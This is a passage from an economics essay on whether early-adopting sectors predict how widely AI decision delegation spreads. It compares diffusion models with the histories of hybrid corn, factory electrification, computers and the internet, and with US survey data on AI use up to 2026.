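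The review-cost rule from the previous section gives such a case. A review costs $2 and catches half of the errors, so an organisation stops reviewing once the AI system's error rate falls below $4 divided by the cost of an error. Suppose that the error rate starts at 4% and halves every year, and that errors cost less than $1,600 in half of all kinds of decision. Suppose also that these costs follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of two doublings. The last column of the table comes from a logistic imitation model with the same starting point and a growth parameter of 0.94 a year. All the numbers are invented.

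| Year | Error rate | Review no longer pays if an error costs less than | Kinds of decision delegated: threshold model | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $100 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | $400 | 16% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.25% | $1,600 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.06% | $6,400 | 84% | 87% |
| 8 | 0.016% | $25,600 | 98% | 98% |

The curves never differ by more than about three points in these years, although one of them describes organisations that pay no attention to each other.

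Hybrid corn had thresholds too. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, quote the economist Richard Sutch's calculation for Iowa during the Depression. Hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre and corn sold for no more than 32 cents a bushel, so the seed had to add about nine bushels an acre to pay for itself. Field tests showed a gain of only four to six bushels. Seed companies sometimes let farmers try the seed first and pay out of the extra harvest, so this calculation probably overstates the obstacle. The price of hybrid seed later fell relative to ordinary seed, from about 3.5 times as much in the late 1930s to 1.8 times by the mid-1950s. At the lower relative price, some farmers who had rightly refused hybrid seed in 1935 would have had good reason to buy it, even without a neighbour's example.

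In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) recalled being "not entirely happy" with a curve in which adoption simply rises with time. His thesis had also tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability, which increased as hybrid yields rose and seed prices fell.

Data on how much each adopter uses a technology can help distinguish the two models. In Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, the people with most to gain adopt first and use the technology most if thresholds drive adoption, so average use per adopter falls as lighter users join. If adoption spreads by word of mouth, adopters at any date are a random sample of everyone who might adopt, so average use stays constant.

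These predictions change if a technology becomes more useful as more people have it. In that case, average use rises and then falls under the threshold model, but keeps rising under imitation. Cabral applied the test to American fax machines up to 1990 and found that pages per machine rose and then fell, as the threshold model predicts. But as machines became cheaper, fewer people probably shared each one, so pages per person may have kept rising. A similar test for AI would compare how many decisions early and late adopters delegate, but would also have to allow for improvements in AI, which could lead everyone to delegate more.

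Cabral also shows that when benefits depend strongly on the number of other users, a small fall in cost can cause a large jump in adoption. A forecaster who extended the earlier, nearly flat part of the curve would miss the jump. This could matter for AI agents that negotiate with other firms' agents, since a firm gains little from having one until its suppliers have them too.

### Why early data hardly reveal the ceiling

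A logistic curve that starts at a share S and has a ceiling K follows the formula

share(t) = K / (1 + ((K − S)/S) × e^(−rt))

where r is the growth parameter. The table compares three curves that all start at 2%.

| Year | Ceiling 30%, r = 0.6 | Ceiling 90%, r = 0.6 | Ceiling 90%, r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 18.0% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 21.7% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
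| 10 | 29.0% | 81.1% | 71.0% |

After two years, the curves with r = 0.6 are half a percentage point apart, although one levels off at 30% and the other at 90%. The Census Bureau's estimates of AI use by sector have standard errors of one to three points, so a survey of that quality could not detect the difference. After four years the gap is almost five points, which the survey might detect. But a forecaster doesn't know the growth parameter either. The curve with a ceiling of 90% and slightly slower growth stays within about half a point of the 30% curve for the first four years, but is 42 points above it after ten.

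The most useful evidence about the ceiling arrives when growth starts to slow, halfway to the ceiling on a logistic curve. For the curves with r = 0.6, that is after 4.4 years if the ceiling is 30% and 6.3 years if it is 90%. Griliches had an advantage because his hybrid corn data ran to 1956, when adoption in many districts was nearly complete. Even so, Meyers and Rhode call his choice of ceilings ad hoc, since he picked whichever ceiling made the data look like a straight line on special graph paper.

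Standard statistical methods tend to put the ceiling too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied the Bass model using data on 12 innovations and simulations. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last period in the data. As they added later periods, the estimated ceiling rose about 5% and q, the model's measure of imitation, fell about 10% for every 10% rise in observed adoption. The same drift appeared in their simulations, even though the Bass model was the correct model for the simulated data. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could overestimate q by 30% and underestimate the ceiling by 20%, so that a true ceiling of 50% would be estimated at 40%.

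The problem was worst when the data were few and noisy and the curve was still far from its ceiling, conditions that describe AI delegation well. Forecasters can't correct for it by raising every estimated ceiling by a quarter, because the estimates don't always drift in the same direction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction can depend on whether the diffusion curve rises faster early or late. In their tests on six innovations, more flexible models made the drift larger.

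The ceiling can also move. Griliches expected the ceiling for hybrid corn to rise as breeders produced better hybrids, and Metcalfe points out that if the ceiling follows its own S-shaped path, adoption can look like one logistic curve on top of another. A forecaster who saw the first curve flatten would conclude that adoption was nearly over. For AI delegation, a better model or a change in the law could raise the ceiling in this way.

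### Lead users, lead markets and the chasm

A late sector's ceiling is hard to estimate from its own early data. An early sector's more complete curve can help only if early adopters resemble the rest in the ways that affect adoption.

The case for predicting late adopters from early ones comes partly from Eric von Hippel, who introduced the idea of lead users in 1986. Lead users have needs that most of a market will have months or years later, and they stand to gain a lot from a solution. In 1988, Glen Urban and von Hippel tested the idea with software for designing circuit boards. Lead users helped develop a concept for a new system, and ordinary users preferred it to the alternatives. But an early adopter is a lead user only if its need later becomes general. A software company that wants AI to repair programs overnight may be a lead user for banks with large computer systems, but not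 for nursing homes.

In 2004, Marian Beise made a related argument about countries. Lead markets are countries that adopt a design early which others later adopt too, as the Nordic countries did with mobile phones. Other countries may be just as early but choose a design that never spreads. To explain the difference, Beise looks at features such as falling costs, demand that anticipates trends elsewhere, a reputation that reassures foreign buyers, and strong competition at home. A forecaster could similarly ask whether an early sector's reasons for adopting AI apply elsewhere. Banks might delegate fraud checks because computing has become cheap, an advantage that will reach other sectors, or because they have decades of labelled fraud cases, an advantage that may not.

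Geoffrey Moore's *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) argues the opposite about high-technology products. Early adopters accept an unfinished product if it promises a big advantage, but the early majority wants something reliable that similar customers already use. The early majority therefore gives little weight to early adopters' recommendations, and many products fail to move from the first group to the second, a gap Moore calls the chasm. Moore drew on his consulting experience, not systematic data, and Rogers replied that past research did not support the idea of a chasm.

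There is better evidence for a temporary slump. In *Riding the Saddle* (2002), Jacob Goldenberg, Barak Libai and Eitan Muller studied sales of consumer electronics and found that between a third and a half of the cases had a "saddle", in which sales peaked early, fell substantially and later rose above the first peak. They attributed this to poor communication between an early market and a main market, so that sales to the early market begin to run out before word of mouth has built up in the main one. A recession, or customers waiting for a better version, could also cause a slump.

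The saddle makes the ceiling even harder to estimate, because a pause between two groups of adopters looks much like the end of growth. If delegation slows in software and finance while the first few hospitals and law firms are just starting, a forecaster should be slow to conclude that it has reached its ceiling.

### Do latecomers adopt faster?

Late adopters can buy a cheaper and more reliable version of an innovation and learn from others' mistakes. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that firms that start using an innovation late tend to replace their older methods faster than firms that start early, and that the same is true of countries.

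Hybrid corn shows the reverse, since farmers in Alabama started planting it later than those in Iowa and also adopted it more slowly. Both findings can hold if adopters are late for different reasons. A firm that waited for proof or for a better machine can move quickly once it has what it was waiting for. A farmer on poor land adopts late because the gain is small, and the gain stays small after he starts. Law firms waiting for software they can trust might therefore catch up with banks quickly, but a small clinic that makes few decisions of any one kind probably won't.

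Average parameters for the Bass model appear to support the idea that countries that start late adopt faster. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give an average q of 0.56 for developing countries and 0.51 for developed ones, but an average p of 0.0003 compared with 0.001. In the model, adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about 13.4 years with the developing countries' averages and 12.2 with the developed countries'. With the same averages, going from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters takes about 7.8 years in developing countries and 8.6 in developed ones. So adoption in developing countries takes longer to get going but rises somewhat faster afterwards.

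The developing countries' q is only 10% higher, and even this difference may be a statistical artefact. Countries that start later usually have shorter data series, which cover less of the adoption curve, and Van den Bulte and Lilien found that such data can inflate q by as much as 30%.

Even when latecomers adopt a technology faster, they may still use it less than early adopters do. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of technologies over two centuries and found that the lag between rich and poor countries in first adopting a technology had shrunk considerably, but the gap in how intensively they used it had grown. If sectors follow the same pattern, late ones might soon start delegating decisions to AI but still delegate only a small share of them.

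### Imitation, shared shocks and thresholds

Early and late adopters may also respond to the same event at different speeds. In *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch, 2011), Sutch argues that some farmers bought hybrid corn after seeing it survive a drought that killed ordinary corn, even though it was a poor investment in normal years. Seed companies spent the extra income on research, which produced better varieties and gave later adopters a reason to follow.

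Meyers and Rhode tested part of this account with newly recovered records. In Iowa field trials between 1926 and 1941, hybrids yielded an average of 14% more than ordinary corn, and extreme drought widened the lead by another 6 to 14 percentage points. Data from a wider area in later years showed no such advantage in droughts, although hybrids still yielded more in most weather. The drought may therefore explain why Iowa's farmers adopted hybrids so quickly, but it is less convincing as a direct reason for adoption elsewhere.

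Sutch's account suggests that early adopters can also influence late ones by paying for improvements that make the technology worth having for others. AI companies likewise earn money from programmers and spend it on models they can also sell to hospitals. A hospital might then adopt AI after software companies do without knowing anything about how those companies use it.

Researchers have mistaken shared shocks for imitation before. In a study from the 1950s and 1960s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel examined how doctors in four American towns began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline, and concluded that they influenced one another. When Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data in 2001 and accounted for drug companies' advertising, the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. Imitation does seem to matter in other cases. *Competitive Diffusion*, for example, attributes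 the slow spread of diesel locomotives to how costly it was for firms to learn from one another.

Each explanation calls for different data.

| Why the late sector follows | What to watch | When the early sector is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| It imitates the early sector | Results in the early sector, and shared staff, suppliers or customers | The sectors have little contact |
| Both respond to a shared shock | The shock, and how long each sector usually takes to respond | The next shock affects only one of them |
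| It has a higher threshold | Costs, error rates and the late sector's own threshold | Improvement stops before reaching that threshold |

Suppose a much better AI model comes out in January. Software companies start to delegate more decisions to AI in February, and insurers in October. If insurers were imitating software companies, bad results at the software companies in March should delay the insurers. If both were responding to the new model and insurers need nine months to test and approve a model, a forecaster could predict the October rise from the release date alone. The software companies' adoption would then be useful mainly as early evidence that the model works.

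A rule that restricts AI in only one sector would help separate these explanations. Suppose a regulator stopped software companies from delegating decisions to AI for a year. If insurers slowed down too, this would suggest imitation, as long as they did not fear the same rule. If insurers carried on as before, a shared shock or thresholds would be more likely.

Thresholds also make lags uneven. In the example with the halving error rate, organisations would delegate decisions where an error costs $400 two years after those where it costs $100, but would take another 5.6 years to delegate those where it costs $20,000. The average lag between early cases would therefore be a poor guide to later ones. If the error rate stopped improving at 0.1%, organisations would never delegate decisions where an error costs more than $4,000, and delegation would level off at about 75% of all kinds of decision.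 For the first five years, this curve would be identical to the one that reaches 98%.

### Diffusion models of AI

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) reports that few researchers have fitted formal diffusion models to AI. It cites a 2020 study by Lee and Oh, who used the Bass model on American AI patents and found that different kinds of AI had quite different life cycles. Dahlke and colleagues (2024) used an imitation model to study how AI and other digital technologies spread among more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Their sample is much larger than Mansfield's, but linked firms also tend to have similar work and staff, so it is still difficult to separate imitation from shared conditions. Phillips (2025) found that AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks at one American higher education institution. Fast early adoption at one institution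 is weak evidence of where adoption will level off there, and even weaker evidence of where it will level off elsewhere.

Roman and Bertolotti propose a model in which each technology grows along a logistic curve, with a ceiling that rises when related technologies are ahead of it. Growth can therefore stop for years and then resume because related technologies have advanced. They ran the model with ten technologies, each connected to five others, and reproduced broad trends in computer chips and large language models. When they added investment, high levels could produce irregular booms and busts. If AI followed such a path, forecasts based on data from a boom would be too high, and those based on data from a bust would be too low.

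The model describes how technologies develop, not decisions by hospitals or banks, and Roman and Bertolotti gave every technology the same growth rate. To use it for sectors, a forecaster would have to estimate which sectors influence each other and how strongly, and data on early sectors have not settled that question. The model's ceilings also never fall, which may be reasonable for technical progress, but regulators can withdraw permission to delegate, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

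## Did early sectors predict the spread of electricity, computers and the internet?

Electricity, computers and the internet each began in a few sectors and then spread through most of the economy. Because the outcomes are known, a forecaster can check whether the first sectors to adopt each technology predicted which others would follow, how soon, and how widely it would be used.

### Electric motors in factories

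A 19th-century factory typically had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long steel shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers replaced this system in stages. In the 1880s they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and 1920s.

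The table's first two percentage columns are calculated from horsepower figures for US factories in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The other two show what a forecaster would have predicted for electric motors by drawing a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling through the shares at two earlier dates.

| Year | Steam engines | Electric motors | Forecast from 1889 and 1899 | Forecast from 1899 and 1909 |
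|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | 0.3% | | |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | | |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 48% | |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 94% | 68% |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | almost 100% | 93% |
| 1939 | 8% | 86% | almost 100% | 99% |

Both forecasts correctly predict that electricity would replace steam, but they put the change much too early. The 1899 forecast for 1909 is almost twice the actual share. An extra decade of data helps, but the forecast for 1919 is 68%, still 15 points too high, and lowering the ceiling to 90% reduces it only to 64%.

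Early growth was a poor guide partly because the first users had unusual reasons to buy motors. In 1889, printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of all electric motor capacity in manufacturing. They needed clean, steady power, often in small amounts. A small steam engine burned seven to ten pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, while a large one could burn as little as 1.5 pounds. Buying electricity from a power station could therefore save money for a small print shop, but usually not for a big mill with an efficient engine.

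Later adopters had more to gain from reorganising their factories than from saving coal. Devine found that fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so using a quarter less of it would cut total costs by less than 1%. With a motor on each machine, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work and use cranes where the belts had been. Engineers at the time often reported that output rose by 20% to 30% with the same machines and workers, though these engineers tended to favour motors.

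These gains took a long time. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and power companies had to expand. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, generating the rest themselves. Owners were also reluctant to scrap working equipment. One shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven shafts until 1962.

The horsepower figures don't distinguish a mill with one motor for 1,200 looms from a factory with a motor on every machine. Nobody collected comprehensive data on these arrangements, so Devine had to use engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies to date the change. Most AI statistics likewise don't separate using AI from delegating decisions to it.

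The figures also overstate how much of the work electricity did. Giving each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines as a group with one motor. Suppose half of a factory's machines share a 100-horsepower steam engine, and the other half have their own electric motors with a combined 500 horsepower. Electricity then makes up 83% of the capacity but drives only half of the machines.

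The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites his article's figure that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting around 1900, two decades after the light bulb was invented. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David recommended taking a long view but stressed that each transition depends on chance and earlier choices. His work therefore gives forecasters a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't give them a standard length for that delay.

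### Did the leading sectors stay ahead?

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared how electricity and computers spread across sectors. They ranked 15 US manufacturing sectors by the share of their horsepower that was electric, and 62 sectors across the economy by the share of computer equipment and software in their capital stock, which also includes buildings and other machinery. They then calculated rank correlations between years, which are 1 if the order of the sectors stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses.

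| Years after the first ranking | Electricity, compared with 1889 | Computers and software, compared with 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

With typical data, a rank correlation of 0.64 means that if one sector was ahead of another at the start, it was still ahead 40 years later about 73% of the time. For computers the equivalent is about 70%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the early rankings were useful. This was true of the 1889 ranking even though motors provided only 0.3% of factory power that year. Rankings from a few years later were much better predictors over short periods. The correlation between the 1899 and 1909 rankings was 0.92 for electricity, and between the 1991 and 2001 rankings it was 0.91 for computers.

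In Jovanovic and Rousseau's tables, the average correlation among the first five rankings is 0.76 for electricity and 0.70 for computers. These figures do not support their statement that the correlations for computers are even higher than those for electricity.

Manufacturing sectors differed most in their use of electricity around 1919, midway through electrification. The late sectors then caught up, but only partly. A forecaster who saw the gaps widening before 1919 could have concluded that the late sectors would never catch up.

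These correlations support the claim that early sectors predict the order of adoption. They may also help predict which sectors will eventually use a technology most, since sectors' electricity rankings in 1889 and 1954 had a correlation of 0.80. But the correlations do not help predict the overall level of use. If every sector had used half as much electricity in 1954, the ranking, and therefore the correlation, would have been the same.

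Electricity and computers spread at different speeds. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of each era to the year the technology reached 1% in the median sector, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Electricity's spread in manufacturing levelled off about 35 years after the start of its era, while computers were still spreading quickly after 30 years. Six of the 62 sectors had computer shares above 5% by 1975, but some sectors hardly adopted computers until after 1985. A forecaster who used electricity's lags to predict the spread of computers would have expected the late sectors to adopt them sooner than they did.

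Computers spread more slowly than electricity even though their price fell much faster. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the 20th century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that a rapid fall in price can itself be a reason to wait. If a system that costs $100,000 today will cost $50,000 next year, a firm that would gain only $30,000 from using it this year should wait. AI also improves quickly, so some late-adopting sectors may be waiting for a better system even though the current one would already be profitable.

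### Business use of the internet

The internet provides the best evidence that wide use of a technology can precede deeper changes in how businesses run. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) studied 86,879 US business sites with more than 100 employees, using data up to the end of 2000. It separated "participation" (basic access such as email and web browsing) from "enhancement" (using the internet to change how the business ran). A site met the threshold for enhancement if it had at least two substantial projects, such as online purchasing, customer service or company-wide planning software.

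They estimated that 88.6% of such sites had basic access but only 12.6% had reached enhancement. A looser definition that included sites still experimenting raised the second figure to 23.2%. Basic access was above 90% in most industries but about 80% in retail. Enhancement was most common in the management of companies (27.9%), a category that includes corporate headquarters, and in media, telecommunications and data processing (26.8%). Finance, professional services, utilities and wholesale trade came next. The rate was below 6% in passenger transport, restaurants and social assistance.

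Basic access spread widely because it was cheap and needed little adaptation. A law firm and a quarry can use the same email program, and it becomes more useful to each as more of their customers get email. Enhancement required what economists call co-invention, the work of adapting a general technology to a particular business. A wholesaler that already used email might still have to correct its product records, connect its website to its stock system, retrain staff and change who approved purchases before it could take orders online.

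In *City or Country*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2004) found further evidence of these costs. Among sites of similar size and industry, those in medium-sized and large cities were slightly less likely than rural ones to have basic access, but 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to have reached enhancement. A likely reason is that outside technical help was easier to find in cities.

Basic access was only weakly related to enhancement across industries and places, and earlier computer use was a better predictor. Forman and colleagues compared their results with a list of the industries that used computers most in the late 1970s and early 1980s, including banks, insurers, utilities and publishers. Those industries still had medium or high rates of enhancement in 2000, and most industries that had made little use of computers were still behind. The main exceptions were wholesale trade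 and water transport. Much of their work involves coordinating the movement of goods, which was hard to do electronically before the internet.

This suggests that a sector's record with earlier technology predicts where it will rank in adopting the next one, unless the new technology does something the old one could not. The pattern partly holds for AI. Information, finance and professional services lead in AI use today and were among the leaders in 2000. But manufacturing, which had medium to high rates of enhancement in 2000, is well below average in AI use.

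The 12.6% figure is weak evidence of how widely enhancement would eventually spread. The study covered a single date, so it cannot show whether adoption was near its limit or had barely started. It also left out government, non-profit organisations and smaller sites, some of which would probably have been among the slowest to adopt.

### Across countries

In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how long countries took to adopt technologies after their invention. The lags varied greatly but tended to be shorter for newer technologies. A forecaster who assumed that mobile phones would take as long as the telephone to reach poor countries would therefore have predicted their arrival too late.

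Comin and Mestieri found that shorter adoption lags do not lead to equal use, so when a technology arrives and how widely it is eventually used need separate forecasts. A poor country might get its first tractors only five years after a rich one that now has one tractor for every ten farm workers. That short lag does not show whether the poor country will reach the same ratio or stop at one for every thousand. The survey *Technology Diffusion* links faster adoption to education and to already having the technologies that the new one builds on. This fits the American evidence that industries with a long history of computing led in business use of the internet.

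AI use varies widely between countries too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that Singapore used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much.

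Yet users in countries with low use were more likely to hand Claude a complete task, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for differences in the kinds of tasks. These users may still have checked the results, so this is not strictly delegation, and the finding covers only one company's product. But it shows that the places that use AI most are not always those where people leave most of the work to it.

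### The problem of hindsight

Electricity, computers and the internet are a biased sample because people study them as general-purpose technologies after seeing them spread. Suppose ten technologies each start in two or three sectors, and three of them later spread to most of the economy. A historian who studies only those three will find that early adoption always led to wide adoption, although it did so for only three of the ten.

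Nuclear reactors mostly stayed in the sectors that first adopted them. The US Navy's first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and commercial power stations followed within a few years. Many people expected nuclear merchant ships and aircraft next. The US government cancelled its nuclear aircraft programme in 1961, and the *Savannah*, an American nuclear cargo and passenger ship, was in service for only about a decade because it cost too much to run. A navy will pay a great deal for a submarine that can stay under water for months, but that reason for adopting reactors does not apply to a shipping company.

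Early data can also come from the wrong sector. Devine's figures show that the capacity of internal combustion engines driving factory machines grew almost fivefold between 1899 and 1909, but their share of total factory drive capacity peaked at about 3%. A forecaster who looked only at factories would have concluded that the engine had little future, even though it was beginning to transform road transport.

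One remedy is to choose the technologies before their outcomes are known. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) compared 21 emerging technologies using online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. It included every technology that the research firm Gartner had listed in its annual "hype cycle" since 1995 and that also appeared as a skill in the job data. The list therefore includes technologies that never became widespread, but not those that never attracted attention.

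For each technology, Goldfarb and colleagues measured how evenly job advertisements were spread across industries, how many were for research jobs, what share of the total those research jobs made up, and how evenly the research jobs were spread. A technology that many industries advertise for but none does research on would score well on only some of these measures. It might be useful without leading to further inventions. Machine learning and related skills, such as data science and language processing, consistently ranked at or near the top. Most of the other technologies seemed unlikely to become general-purpose in their current form.

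The job measures also helped predict later changes in a patent-based measure, beyond what past patent data could predict, which is similar to how a leading indicator is tested. But patents measure invention, not adoption, and there is no agreed list of general-purpose technologies to check the ranking against. The study ended before chatbots became popular, so knowledge of their success could not have influenced it. It supports a forecast that AI use will reach many sectors, but it does not cover who makes the final decisions in those sectors.

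Even successful technologies can take decades to spread. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues tracked new technologies through patents, job advertisements and company earnings calls. They found that 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact came from two parts of the US, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor. Hiring for related jobs then took around 50 years to spread to other places. Most of the first jobs required a high level of skill, and skill requirements fell only gradually.

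The 50-year figure is an estimate, since the job advertisements cover only about a decade. It also refers to jobs that involve the technology, and these spread more slowly than use of the technology. Every office in a town can use email without any employer there hiring a network engineer. If AI had a similar lag, many organisations would use it long before they had specialists who could adapt it to their work and check its decisions.

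### Is AI spreading faster?

By most comparisons, people have taken up AI unusually quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI spread faster than the personal computer and had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. According to Appel and colleagues, AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five. The share of American employees who said they used AI at work doubled from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. The personal computer took about 20 years from its first mass-market version in 1981 to reach most American homes.

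These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau count from the invention of the microprocessor in 1971, and by that measure the personal computer took about 30 years to reach most homes. The figures for AI usually start with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but banks had already used machine learning to detect fraud for years, and an earlier start date would make AI's spread look slower.

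AI's lead is also less obvious among businesses. By the end of 2000, six or seven years after the web opened to commerce, 88.6% of larger business sites in the US had basic internet access. In autumn 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks. The two surveys covered different kinds of workplace, and having an internet connection is an easier standard to meet than recent use of AI. Still, the claim that AI is spreading faster than the internet is based mainly on data about individual users.

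People can also start using AI quickly without quickly delegating decisions to it. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, much as an office could start using email. Letting software approve insurance claims is more like the projects that only 12.6% of business sites had carried out by 2000, because the insurer has to connect its records, test the system and decide who handles complaints.

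The case for comparing AI with these technologies is that it needs similar complementary investment. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that economists generally attribute differences in adoption to the cost of co-invention, which varies between firms. If this cost also holds back AI delegation, sectors with good data and technical staff should delegate sooner, and the rest should take years to follow. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that steam power and electricity profoundly changed American jobs, but over decades. They think AI could be as important, but that it is probably too early to judge its full effects.

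But Agrawal and colleagues also point out that each general-purpose technology has its own features. AI runs on computers and networks that most firms already have, so an office can use it without waiting for the equivalent of power stations and wires to be built. AI may also reduce the cost of co-invention. A factory owner in 1905 needed an engineer to redesign the building around electric motors, while a wholesaler today can ask an AI system to help correct its product records and write the software that connects them. If AI can do much of this work, late sectors could adopt it sooner than they adopted electricity or computers.

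The history is also less useful for predicting delegation because motors and email programs left decisions to people. People still chose what cloth a motor-driven loom would weave and whether to accept an order that arrived by email. Factory owners had to judge whether motors were reliable and worth the money, but they did not have to settle who would be responsible for a motor's decisions. Credit scoring and automatic elevators are closer precedents for that problem, although each involved only a narrow range of decisions.

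## Since 2023, have early AI adopters predicted what later ones did?

The record of AI adoption is short, but forecasters can test it more strictly than the history of electricity or computers, because firms, analysts and AI companies made predictions as AI spread. Some predictions were about how many firms would use AI, and others were about whether late adopters would catch up with early adopters or start working the way they do.

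### Did firms do what they planned?

The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Most businesses don't use AI yet, so the answers include many late adopters' forecasts of their own behaviour. If these forecasts are good, data from early sectors are worth collecting only if they predict late adopters' behaviour better than the forecasts do.

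The table compares what firms expected with what they later reported. It separates answers to the old question, about producing goods or services, from answers to the broader new one. The straight-line forecast extends the average growth since the first survey that used the same wording.

| Asked in | Wording | Used AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Straight-line forecast | Used it later |
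|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Old | 5.4% | 6.6% | 7.8% | About 5.7% (September 2024) |
| Start of 2025 | Old | About 6% | About 9% | About 7% | About 9% (end of June 2025) |
| September 2025 | Old | About 10% | About 14% | About 11% | Unknown |
| End of 2025 | New | About 18% | About 21% | Too few surveys | 21.7% (end of June 2026) |
| Spring 2026 | New | 19.8% | At most 23% | About 23% | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

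The old series began at 3.7% in September 2023, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Allen reports that use grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies the 5.7% for September 2024. The 6% for the start of 2025 is an estimate from the earlier trend. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* supplies the figures for September and the end of 2025. Kent Applied supplies the later results, which use the new wording.

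In early 2024, firms expected a rise of 1.2 points by the autumn. The actual rise was about 0.3, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

Their plans at the start of 2025 were much more useful, because they correctly predicted that growth would speed up. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use didn't speed up until the beginning of 2025. A leading indicator should move first in this way, but we can't tell from a single change of pace whether the six-month lead is consistent. Canadian data suggest that the acceleration wasn't limited to the American survey. Statistics Canada (2025) found that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or deliver services doubled from 6.1% to 12.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2025.

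In 2026, more businesses used AI than had expected to. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to use AI, but 24.6% were using it by early October. Extending the past trend in a straight line would have been about as accurate as relying on businesses' expectations.

A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, also found that firms' predictions had become more accurate by late 2025, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. This is hard to reconcile with Census Bureau estimates that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, an increase of almost half. By those estimates, firms' first predictions were too low, so the evidence that they were too optimistic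 at first is weaker than it seems.

The later matches are also less impressive than they look. Firms that already use AI normally expect to keep using it, so at the end of 2025 about 18 of the expected 21 percentage points could have come from existing users. The forecast added only about three points to current use, and the actual rise was nearly four. Errors by individual firms can also cancel out. If five firms in a hundred drop their plans to use AI and five others adopt it without having planned to, the total will still match the forecast.

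Firms made their most ambitious prediction in September 2025, when they expected AI use to rise about four points in six months, as much as it had in the whole previous year. That prediction can't be tested because the bureau changed the question that November.

Firms' plans do not suggest that the ranking of sectors will change soon. In spring 2026, about 42% of information firms, 39% of finance firms and 17% of retailers expected to use AI within six months, the same order as for current use. Retailers expected a smaller percentage-point increase than finance firms did.

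### Have late sectors caught up?

The order of sectors has been stable so far. Information firms had by far the highest rate in 2023 and were still ahead in spring 2026. Professional services, finance and manufacturing ranked in the same order in late 2025 under both wordings. Finance came closest to changing places. Its rate rose 9.3 points in the year to September 2025, from about 7% to about 17%, but professional services had reached 22.6%.

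It is harder to say whether late sectors are catching up. Allen's figures from the survey of workers allow a comparison over one year, with the 2024 shares calculated from the growth rates he gives.

| Industry | Workers using generative AI, November 2024 | November 2025 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
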